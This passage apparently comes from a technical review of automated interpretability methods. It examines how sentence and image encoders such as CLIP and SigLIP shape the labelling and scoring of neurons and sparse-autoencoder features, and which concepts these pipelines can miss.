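ConceptSim varied a lot between datasets, so Le Bail and colleagues standardised it by the mean and spread of the similarities between sentences in each dataset. A standardised score of 0 means a feature's sentences are no more alike than the average pair of sentences in that dataset. The CLIP and mpnet grades lacked this kind of baseline. Independent component analysis, whose features are active on every sentence, scored 0.01 to 0.06. ClassifSAE scored 0.35 to 0.47, the highest of the five methods on six of the seven target networks. On the largest network, a Llama model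 with 8 billion parameters, ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher than ClassifSAE (0.39 against 0.37).

This test is less circular than using CLIP to grade CLIP-Dissect, because MiniLM played no part in selecting the features. But which features count as good still depends on how MiniLM measures similarity. A feature for football news will score well, while one for sarcasm will probably score badly, because sarcastic sentences can be about anything and sentence encoders tend to emphasise topic.

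High ConceptSim also does not mean that the target network relies on a feature. Le Bail and colleagues measured reliance separately by switching off each feature and counting how often the predicted class changed among the sentences that activate it. On BERT, switching off features changed 29.7% of predictions for HI-Concept, a rival method, and 9.9% for ClassifSAE, yet ClassifSAE had the higher standardised ConceptSim, at 0.45 against 0.18. HI-Concept's training explicitly rewards an effect on predictions, so its lead there is expected. On the Llama model, ClassifSAE scored higher than HI-Concept on both measures.

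Embeddings can also compare descriptions with each other. When van der Ben and colleagues varied the texts and models in their pipeline, they used the encoder E5-small-v2 to measure how much the descriptions changed. The similarity stayed high even when the descriptions' scores varied widely, and they conclude that monitoring similarity cannot reveal unstable scores. The descriptions may have stayed much the same while the scoring texts changed. But the encoder may also have given high similarities to descriptions that differ in ways that matter, such as "biographical information" and "proper nouns". Comparing descriptions of unrelated features would help decide between these explanations by showing how low the encoder's similarities go.

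### Labelling with CLIP and scoring with SigLIP

A natural remedy for circularity is to use one encoder for labelling and another for scoring. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, do this with an extension of SemanticLens. For each image $x^+$ that strongly activates a neuron, their method finds the image $x^-$ that CLIP considers most similar among those that activate the neuron less than average. It then removes from the first vector some of what the two have in common:

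$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi$ gives CLIP's vector, scaled to length one, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the shared direction to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. The method averages these vectors, weighted by activation, and chooses the label closest to the average. One neuron's top images nearly all showed spiders on webs, and the older tools labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The comparison images contained spiders and insects without webs, and the new method chose "spider web", which activated the neuron much more strongly.

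Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units from each of four target networks, two ResNets and two SAEs trained on CLIP's activations, and scored the units' labels in three ways. "Generated images" in the table is the unit's mean response to pictures generated from its label, as a percentage of its highest response to any probing image. "AUC" is the chance that the unit responds more strongly to one of those pictures than to a random photograph. "SigLIP correlation" is the correlation between the unit's responses to real photographs and SigLIP's scores for how well the label fits each one. All figures are averages over the four networks, with labels from a fixed list.

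| Tool | Generated images | AUC | SigLIP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

The new method beats SemanticLens on all three scores, so its advantage is not limited to how CLIP represents the images. But the best tool depends on the score. Linear explanations come third on generated images and first with SigLIP. Bouanani and colleagues point out that this tool learns to predict a neuron's full range of activations from an encoder's soft labels, which is close to what the SigLIP score measures. Changing the encoder therefore removes only one source of circularity, because a score can also favour a tool that optimises for something similar to what the score measures.

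In another of their experiments, the target network was a CLIP model, and a CLIP model also picked the comparison images and measured how well labels separated them from the activating images. Showing a labelling model both sets of images raised the labels' similarity to the activating images by 1.0% and lowered their similarity to the comparison images by 0.6%. These small changes are weak evidence, given that CLIP models filled all three roles. The SigLIP correlation is better evidence, and it rose for all but one of the labelling models.

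The method also gives a glimpse of the encoder's limits. An image pair with nearly identical CLIP vectors but very different activations suggests a distinction that the target network makes and the encoder barely registers. On images of skin lesions, the average similarity between the activating and comparison images was 0.96, even though the encoder specialised in such images. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.96, removing the shared direction completely leaves a vector with a length of only

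$$\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$$

What remains after full removal may be mostly noise. With only the eight diagnostic classes as labels, full removal scored 0.122, against 0.183 for plain SemanticLens. Bouanani and colleagues had to use a third encoder to compute these scores because they had no image generator for skin lesions. Independent checks may be hardest to find in specialised fields like this one, where they matter most.

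### Which scores notice a bad label?

A label's score should fall when the label becomes too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 scoring measures behave this way. All of them compare a feature's activation on each input with whether the concept is present in that input. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes half of the concept's occurrences, as if someone had labeled a neuron that responds to all cats "black cat". The *extra labels test* adds random occurrences until there are twice as many, as if someone had labeled a neuron that responds only to dogs "animal".

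A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of features in both tests. The experiments covered eight combinations of datasets and networks, including two GPT-2 models. Oikarinen and colleagues also required measures to pass on simulated features that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the average share of real features whose score dropped.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
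|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUC, concept predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
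| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |

Recall is the share of a feature's strongest activating inputs that contain the concept. A common user study measures much the same thing by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether a label fits them. "Animal" fits every picture of a dog, so such a study cannot reveal that the label is too broad for a dog neuron. F1, which combines precision and recall, also passed, as did cosine similarity between the two lists. But cosine similarity dropped sharply in another test when the researchers added 1 to every activation, so they recommend correlation instead.

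Most failures come from rare concepts. If a feature matches its concept perfectly and both occur in a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, deleting half the occurrences lowers accuracy by only $\gamma/2$. For a concept found in one image per thousand, like an ImageNet class, that is a drop of 0.0005. Overlap, by contrast, falls by one half however rare the concept is. SAE features usually fire rarely, so this problem especially affects them.

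Encoder errors can produce the same changes as these tests. If SigLIP misses a concept in half of the images that contain it, those images are missing from the list, and the overlap score falls just as it would for a label that is too narrow. Precision would hardly change, but it also wouldn't reveal a label that really is too narrow. No formula that uses only the two lists can distinguish a label error from an encoder error.

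Human annotations can separate the two. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues paired each feature with every candidate label and checked whether a measure ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They ran the test with human annotations, then with SigLIP's outputs for the same images. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Known concepts | Correlation, human | Correlation, SigLIP | Precision-recall, human | Precision-recall, SigLIP |
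|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | 0.940 | 0.703 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.964 | 0.867 |

On ordinary ImageNet classes, SigLIP was almost as good as human annotation. When broader categories were included, its ranking score for correlation fell by 0.24 relative to human annotation. This is direct evidence that the usual known-answer test makes encoders look better than they are. Correlation also ranked the pairs better than the precision-recall measure with human annotations, but worse with SigLIP's judgements.

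Oikarinen and colleagues also used a network trained to detect 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour, before it identifies the species. The correct label for each unit that detects an attribute is that attribute, rather than the name of an object. Running CLIP-Dissect or SemanticLens on these units could make the test harder, because it would test the encoder on finer distinctions than class names do.

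### Shuffled descriptions and untrained networks

When no correct answer exists, a researcher can pair features with random descriptions and see how far the score falls. Oikarinen and Weng did this when they had people rate CLIP-Dissect's labels from 1 to 5. The real labels averaged 3.57, and labels drawn at random from the concept set averaged 2.61. A middling rating can therefore be close to what a random label would get.

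Kopf and colleagues ran similar checks on PRISM. Their main score is an AUC, the chance that a feature responds more strongly to a text written to match its description than to a control text. It fell from 0.85 to 0.68 with random sentences and to 0.65 with shuffled descriptions. The drop after shuffling shows that PRISM's descriptions contain information about their own features.

The shuffled score is still well above 0.5, the chance level for a single description. PRISM generates five descriptions per feature, and choosing the best of several raises the score even when all of them are unrelated to the feature. If such AUCs varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14, the best of five would average about 0.66. Whatever the cause, PRISM's advantage is better measured from 0.65 than from 0.5, which reduces it from 0.35 to 0.20. This is also the version of AUC that often fails to detect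 labels that are too narrow.

These checks do not isolate the encoder's contribution. To isolate it, a researcher could keep the real activating excerpts but divide them into five groups at random instead of by their embeddings. If the resulting descriptions scored just as well, that would suggest the encoder's grouping contributes little to this score.

A more radical control replaces the target network with one whose weights are random. This network has learned no concepts, so any that a tool reports must come from the data or the tool. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. An automated pipeline scored the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models.

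A random network still turns the same word into the same input vector every time, so some of its features can respond consistently to particular words. Descriptions of those features can be accurate without describing anything learned in training, so a high score alone is not evidence of learned concepts.

Heap and colleagues' pipeline used language models to write and score the descriptions, so their result does not measure the influence of an encoder. Testing on an untrained network would also be useful for tools that use an encoder, such as PRISM. PRISM's encoder would probably still group each neuron's excerpts by topic, because web text has topics whether or not the neuron responds to them. Gemini could then write five sensible and quite different descriptions, and PRISM would count the neuron as polysemantic. If neurons in trained and untrained networks received similar polysemanticity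 scores, the scores would mostly reflect the text collection and the encoder.

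## Evidence of concepts that embedding-based pipelines miss

Suppose a target network has a feature for palm trees, but an interpretability tool's results never mention them. The tool's vocabulary may lack the term, its encoder may fail to represent the concept well, or its probing dataset may contain no palm trees. A researcher can distinguish these causes by changing one part of the pipeline at a time, since each cause would lead to a different result.

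| Cause | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary gap | Add the missing label and change nothing else | The feature now receives that label |
| Encoder blind spot | Embed inputs that contain the concept and close matches that do not | The feature responds differently to the two sets, but their vectors hardly differ |
| Gap in the probing dataset | Write or generate inputs that contain the concept | The feature responds strongly to the new inputs |

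Testing the dataset first makes sense, because a new label cannot help if no input contains the concept. If no feature responds to new inputs that contain the concept, the network may not have learned it, or may represent it only through several features together.

All these tests require someone to already suspect that palm trees are the missed concept. The comparison images of Bouanani and colleagues can point to a blind spot without such a guess, but a person still has to work out which difference between two images the neuron responds to.

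### Neurons that matched no label

The clearest documented case of missed concepts is the ox example in SemanticLens. Dreyer and colleagues labelled neurons from a list of 56 terms written for the class "ox", but the neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks matched an empty prompt at least as well as any term on the list. The list covered body parts, colours, breeds, landscapes and farm work, but had no term for a palm tree, a person or a watermark. It included some related terms, such as "branches" and "Hinduism", but these did not match the neurons closely enough to serve as labels.

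In a later audit of the same network, Dreyer and colleagues added "palm tree", "indian person" and "copyright watermark" to a list of concepts that should not matter for recognising an ox. All three then matched neurons that the network used for the ox class. The encoder could therefore represent these concepts, and they had been missed because the original list omitted them. SemanticLens's general-purpose list does include "palm", so even within one study, the choice of list can determine whether a concept appears.

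The missed concepts also affected the network's predictions. Dreyer and colleagues generated separate pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree and a cart, and the network's "ox" scores for these were easy to distinguish from its scores for real photographs of oxen. But when they combined all three in one picture, without an ox, "ox" was among the network's top five guesses more than half the time. An auditor who relied only on the first list would have missed part of the reason for these guesses.

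Inspecting the unmatched neurons is therefore a useful check for missed concepts, and it takes little work if the analyst first keeps only the neurons that matter for the prediction being studied. CLIP-Dissect always assigns the best available label, so it leaves no neurons unmatched unless the analyst adds a minimum score.

Checking for unmatched neurons is better at finding missing labels than at finding concepts the encoder can't distinguish. If the encoder gives an Angus and every other cow nearly the same vector, a neuron that responds to Angus cattle will match "cow" well and never appear among the unmatched neurons. Neurons can also match poorly for reasons other than a missing label. Dreyer and colleagues attribute low scores in VGG-16, an older classifier, to neurons that respond to several concepts or to very abstract ones. Adding labels may therefore not explain an unmatched neuron.

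### Removing the fixed list

Some newer tools try to avoid vocabulary gaps by generating labels as they go. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept for a neuron in an image network, and an image generator draws it. The neuron's responses to the pictures then guide the next proposal. Because the method generates its own pictures, it can also fill gaps in the probing dataset. It can still miss a concept that the language model never proposes or that the generator cannot draw.

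An "open vocabulary" tool may still consider only a limited set of words. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a segmentation model to mark where each concept appears in a picture, and the user can choose the concepts freely. But the model produces one map per concept, and all the maps must fit in memory at once. With 10,000 common English words and maps of 224 by 224 pixels, the maps for a single picture would take about 2 GB at four bytes per value. The user therefore has to choose a smaller set, and the paper acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how complete that set is.

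### Features that the probing data never activated

A gap in the probing dataset can make a feature seem to do nothing. Researchers call a feature "dead" if no input in their dataset activates it, and up to 29% of features are dead in some SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested whether inputs outside the dataset could activate such features.

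They needed clues about a feature that had no activating examples, so they looked at its effect on the target network's output. Each feature has a vector $\mathbf{v}_f$ that it adds to the network's internal state when it is active. The network's last step multiplies that state by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying the same step to the feature's vector alone shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely:

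$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling the network normally applies before its last step. A second method sets the feature to a high value while the network processes random texts, then records which tokens' scores change most. Neither method uses a sentence encoder.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied both methods to a sample of 1,850 dead features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences that seemed likely to activate it, and a program made another 1,450 sequences from the tokens the two methods had identified. Of the features from the residual stream (the running state that every layer adds to), 62% activated on at least one of these inputs, compared with only 9.1% of those from the feed-forward blocks.

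These results show that features are often labeled "dead" only because the dataset lacked a suitable input. They are weaker evidence that each revived feature represents a concept. For 73% of the revived features, the successful input was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, while Gemini's sentences worked for only 12%. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some inputs might activate a feature by accident. Testing each feature on inputs written for other features would show how often that happens.

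A gap in the dataset would be harder to notice in PRISM. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that taking examples from one corpus can prevent the discovery of patterns that are rare or absent in it. PRISM's corpus is English web text, so if a feature responds mainly to Hebrew, PRISM will still return five descriptions of the English excerpts that activate it most. The descriptions may be accurate for those excerpts but miss what the feature mostly does.

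### Grouping examples by the target network's own signals

Grouping examples by what happens inside a target network can show whether an encoder merges examples that the network treats differently. PURE and Neuron Embeddings both group examples by how much each input to a neuron contributes to the neuron's response.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* starts from $\mathbf{h}$, the network's internal state at the activating token, and multiplies each coordinate by the neuron's own input weight $\mathbf{w}$ for that coordinate:

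$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{w}$$

The coordinates of $\mathbf{e}$ sum to the neuron's total input, apart from a constant. The vector therefore shows which parts of the internal state caused the response, and its coordinates are zero for parts that don't affect the neuron.

The feature that fires on negated sentences about drugs and bridges shows why this helps. Suppose the target network's state has one coordinate for topic and one for negation, with (1, 1) for the drug sentences and (-1, 1) for the bridge sentences. The cosine between these vectors is 0. If the neuron's weights are 0.1 for topic and 1 for negation, the weighted vectors are (0.1, 1) and (-0.1, 1). Their cosine is about 0.98, so the examples now form one group.

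The paper tested the method on GPT2-small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, it kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. Compared with the unweighted state, weighting reduced the median distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. However, tighter groups are not necessarily more accurate, especially since the two sets of distances come from different vector spaces.

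One neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1. A person reading only a few top examples would probably conclude that the neuron had a single meaning. Grouping the examples revealed the rare behaviour, but the paper does not test whether an external sentence encoder would miss it in the same examples.

*PURE* applies much the same idea to image classifiers. For neuron $k$, it multiplies the activation $A_i$ of each unit $i$ in the layer below by how much a small change in that unit would change the neuron's response:

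$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

For an active neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, the derivative is the input weight, so this calculation is the same as in Neuron Embeddings. PURE then uses k-means to group the 100 images that most activate the neuron by these contributions.

The paper used CLIP distances between the cropped images to compare PURE's groups with groups based on all the activations in the neuron's own layer and with groups based on DINOv2. PURE separated the images better than the activations did and almost as well as DINOv2, in three sizes of ResNet and for two to five groups.

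The weak result for activations shows that using the target network's own signals is not enough. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations also reflected aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the pictures. This separated similar examples, much as a passage's overall topic can affect PRISM's groups. Contributions to one neuron are more specific to what it does.

Neither paper demonstrates a case where an external encoder groups together images that the target network separates. The clearest disagreement in *PURE* is the opposite case. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in different groups. SemanticLens's polysemanticity score could therefore count one concept as two.

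*PURE* scores its groups by CLIP distances, which would also make a merged group hard to recognise. If the network separates two kinds of image that CLIP places close together, dividing them improves those distances very little. The paper assumes that embeddings from large pretrained models are "ideal indicators" of human interpretability, and lists this assumption among its limitations. For one neuron whose top images include many lacewings (a kind of insect), the contributions put the lacewing images very close together, and the resulting groups differed from CLIP's. The paper treats this as a failure of its method. That may be right, since photographs of one class share many features, but CLIP distances can't show whether the network uses the division.

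For a better test, a researcher could look for pairs of examples that are in the same group when sorted by CLIP embeddings but in different groups when sorted by contributions. The researcher could then suppress one set of contributing units and check whether the neuron stops responding to one kind of example but not the other. *PURE* suggests evaluating in controlled settings or with human feedback.

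### Syntax, position and algorithmic steps

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that its descriptions may miss complex syntactic structures and algorithmic concepts, because these are hard to put into ordinary language. The encoder can add to the problem before labelling begins. For example, a feature might fire on the first word of a sentence, whatever the sentence is about, but PRISM's encoder will probably group the excerpts by topic because they don't mark where the feature fired.

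Target networks seem to have features for this kind of detail. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) lists examples from earlier work on language models, including "Something that ends in 'it'" and two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. Encoders also did poorly on numbers when embedding models were tested alone, so numbers appear in both kinds of evidence. But the paper also lists a feature for phrases that emphasise negation or absence, from an SAE trained on text embeddings of US Congress speeches. This fits the earlier evidence that an encoder's vectors can contain negation even where it barely affects their cosine similarity.

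PRISM also finds some concepts related to form. The paper sorts all of its descriptions into 50 broad themes per network, including "Structured Data" for GPT-2 XL and "Pattern Matching" for GPT-2 Small. These themes are good evidence that such pipelines can find syntactic concepts, but they do not show how many the pipelines miss.

Errors about form can also occur without an encoder. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B by hand, along with their descriptions from Delphi, a widely used tool that has a language model read activating examples directly. One feature was described as activating on "short substrings", but it actually activated on tokens ending in "u". Replacing the encoder would not fix this error, because the language model missed the pattern.

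The evidence that embedding-based pipelines miss algorithmic steps is mostly theoretical. For example, a feature might fire when adding two numbers requires carrying a digit, so that it responds to 27 + 35 and 48 + 16 but not to 21 + 35. An encoder will probably give all three sums similar vectors, and a label such as "addition problems" would fit the activating examples well. To find the carrying rule, someone would have to compare sums that need a carry with sums that do not. No published experiment has tested a feature like this by swapping encoders.

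Methods based on the network's output also have trouble with position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that their methods can describe only what the network's vocabulary can express, and that features for position may not be easy to put into words.

### Features defined by what they make the network say next

Some features are easier to explain by their effects than by their causes. Paulo and colleagues, who proposed embedding scoring, call these *output features* in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They define them as features that cause a property of the output that is easy to describe. Their example is a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern.

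A sentence encoder cannot recover a feature's effect on the target network's output from the activating texts alone, because that effect depends on the network's weights. The words that follow may give a clue when the excerpt includes them, but nothing marks them as relevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and society and makes words about war more likely. This combination suggests phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". An encoder could group the examples by industry or social issue without showing what they have in common.

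To test descriptions of such effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the network wrote short texts, then did the same with two random features. A language model judge chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so chance accuracy was 33%. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples and 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on the tokens that the feature promotes. Descriptions based on activating examples better predicted which inputs activate a feature, and combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

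The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the descriptions were similar. In 23%, the output suggested a broader concept than the inputs did, and in another 23%, the two covered different but compatible aspects. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 7 of their 50 features were output features that Delphi had described only by their inputs. The sample is small and comes from one layer, and deciding what counts as an output feature requires judgement. Delphi does not group the examples with an encoder, so the problem is not limited to embedding-based pipelines. Any tool that uses only activating inputs can miss a feature's effect on the model's output.

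Common scoring methods can make the omission harder to notice. A human expert wrote that one of these features anticipates a next token related to applications. A language model that used this explanation to predict which texts activate the feature scored 55%, compared with 85.5% when it used Delphi's description of the inputs. Across 27 features, human explanations averaged 58.0% on this test and Delphi's averaged 85.1%. With an embedding-based score, human explanations averaged 85.9% and Delphi's 87.5%. The embedding score penalised the human explanations much less, but it hardly distinguished between two very different kinds of explanation.

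### Concepts with no human name

The windmill-and-ear neuron can at least be described as "triangular shapes", but other features combine things that people rarely consider together. Dreyer and colleagues found a ResNet50 neuron that responds to a mop-like texture, which the network uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. Another neuron responds to a spotted texture that helps the network recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers.

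A list of object names can describe only part of what these neurons do. A longer list may help if it includes the right texture, but not if that texture has no name. An encoder trained on captions is also likely to place dogs and burritos far apart, which would give the neuron a low clarity score in SemanticLens. Dreyer and colleagues intend the score to be low for very abstract concepts whose examples seem unrelated. A low score may correctly predict that people will find the neuron confusing, even though the network uses it for one consistent purpose.

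Both textures still have usable descriptions, because a person looked at the examples and invented them. These cases show that people can find concepts outside an ordinary vocabulary by inspecting examples. Concepts that neither people nor language models can describe would not appear in a collection of such cases, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how common those concepts are.

### What sparse autoencoders can miss

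Using the target network's own activations does not remove all outside assumptions. Many pipelines explain SAE features, and those features may already lack a concept before the pipeline uses an embedding model. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, because they do not need a list of concepts in advance. But an SAE's design affects which concepts it can separate.

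*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses which concepts suit three common SAE designs. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active when a weighted sum of the network's activations exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, the design used for Gemma Scope, has the same kind of boundary. Both designs work best when one flat boundary can separate a concept from all the others.

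Concepts that differ in strength can violate this condition. Suppose three equally common concepts lie along one line, at -3, 1 and 3. A feature that fires above 0 responds to the concepts at 1 and 3, while one that fires below 2 responds to those at -3 and 1. No feature with a single threshold can isolate the concept at 1.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the problem on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. They measured how well a feature matched a concept with the F1 score, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

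$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ReLU and JumpReLU features reached a score of 1.0 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for a concept that it could not. A feature scores 0.5 if, for example, it fires on every example of the concept and on twice as many examples of other things. A description of that feature would probably mix several concepts, regardless of which sentence encoder grouped its examples.

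TopK SAEs have more flexible boundaries because their features compete, with only the $k$ strongest active for each input. Their weakness is that $k$ is the same for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. In a second experiment, five artificial concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK captured at least 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ exceeded the concept's number of dimensions.

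To show that the design was responsible, Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE. It measures the squared distance from an activation $x$ to a set of learned reference points $W_i$ and converts the distances into feature values:

$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d(x,W)),\qquad d_i=\|x-W_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax makes the values non-negative, makes them sum to one and sets many to zero. $\lambda$ controls how quickly a feature's value falls with distance. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1.0 on both two-dimensional concepts. Of the four designs, it also produced the features most specific to single classes on DINOv2's activations for ten classes of ImageNet photographs.

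SpaDE makes its own assumption, close to that of k-means, that concepts are separated in Euclidean distance. It can also split one concept into overly specific features, and Hindupur and colleagues do not present it as the best design for every purpose. They built the artificial data to violate the other designs' assumptions, so those experiments show that concepts can be lost but not how often this happens in a large language model. All the concepts they studied were mutually exclusive, unlike most concepts in ordinary text.

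Researchers often compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use, but these measures may not reveal missed concepts. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work, Hindupur and colleagues argue that they are not enough to judge how well an SAE finds concepts. Training two SAE designs on the same activations and looking for concepts that only one recovers would be more informative.

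A concept can also be spread across several features. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture such a shape. A group of feature directions can span the space that contains it, or individual features can mark points along it. A tool that describes one feature at a time may then report separate days, or parts of the week that are hard to name, and miss the cycle. An external encoder could help, because descriptions of Monday and Tuesday are likely to have similar vectors. A map such as Concept Explorer's might place those features side by side and give the analyst a reason to study them together.
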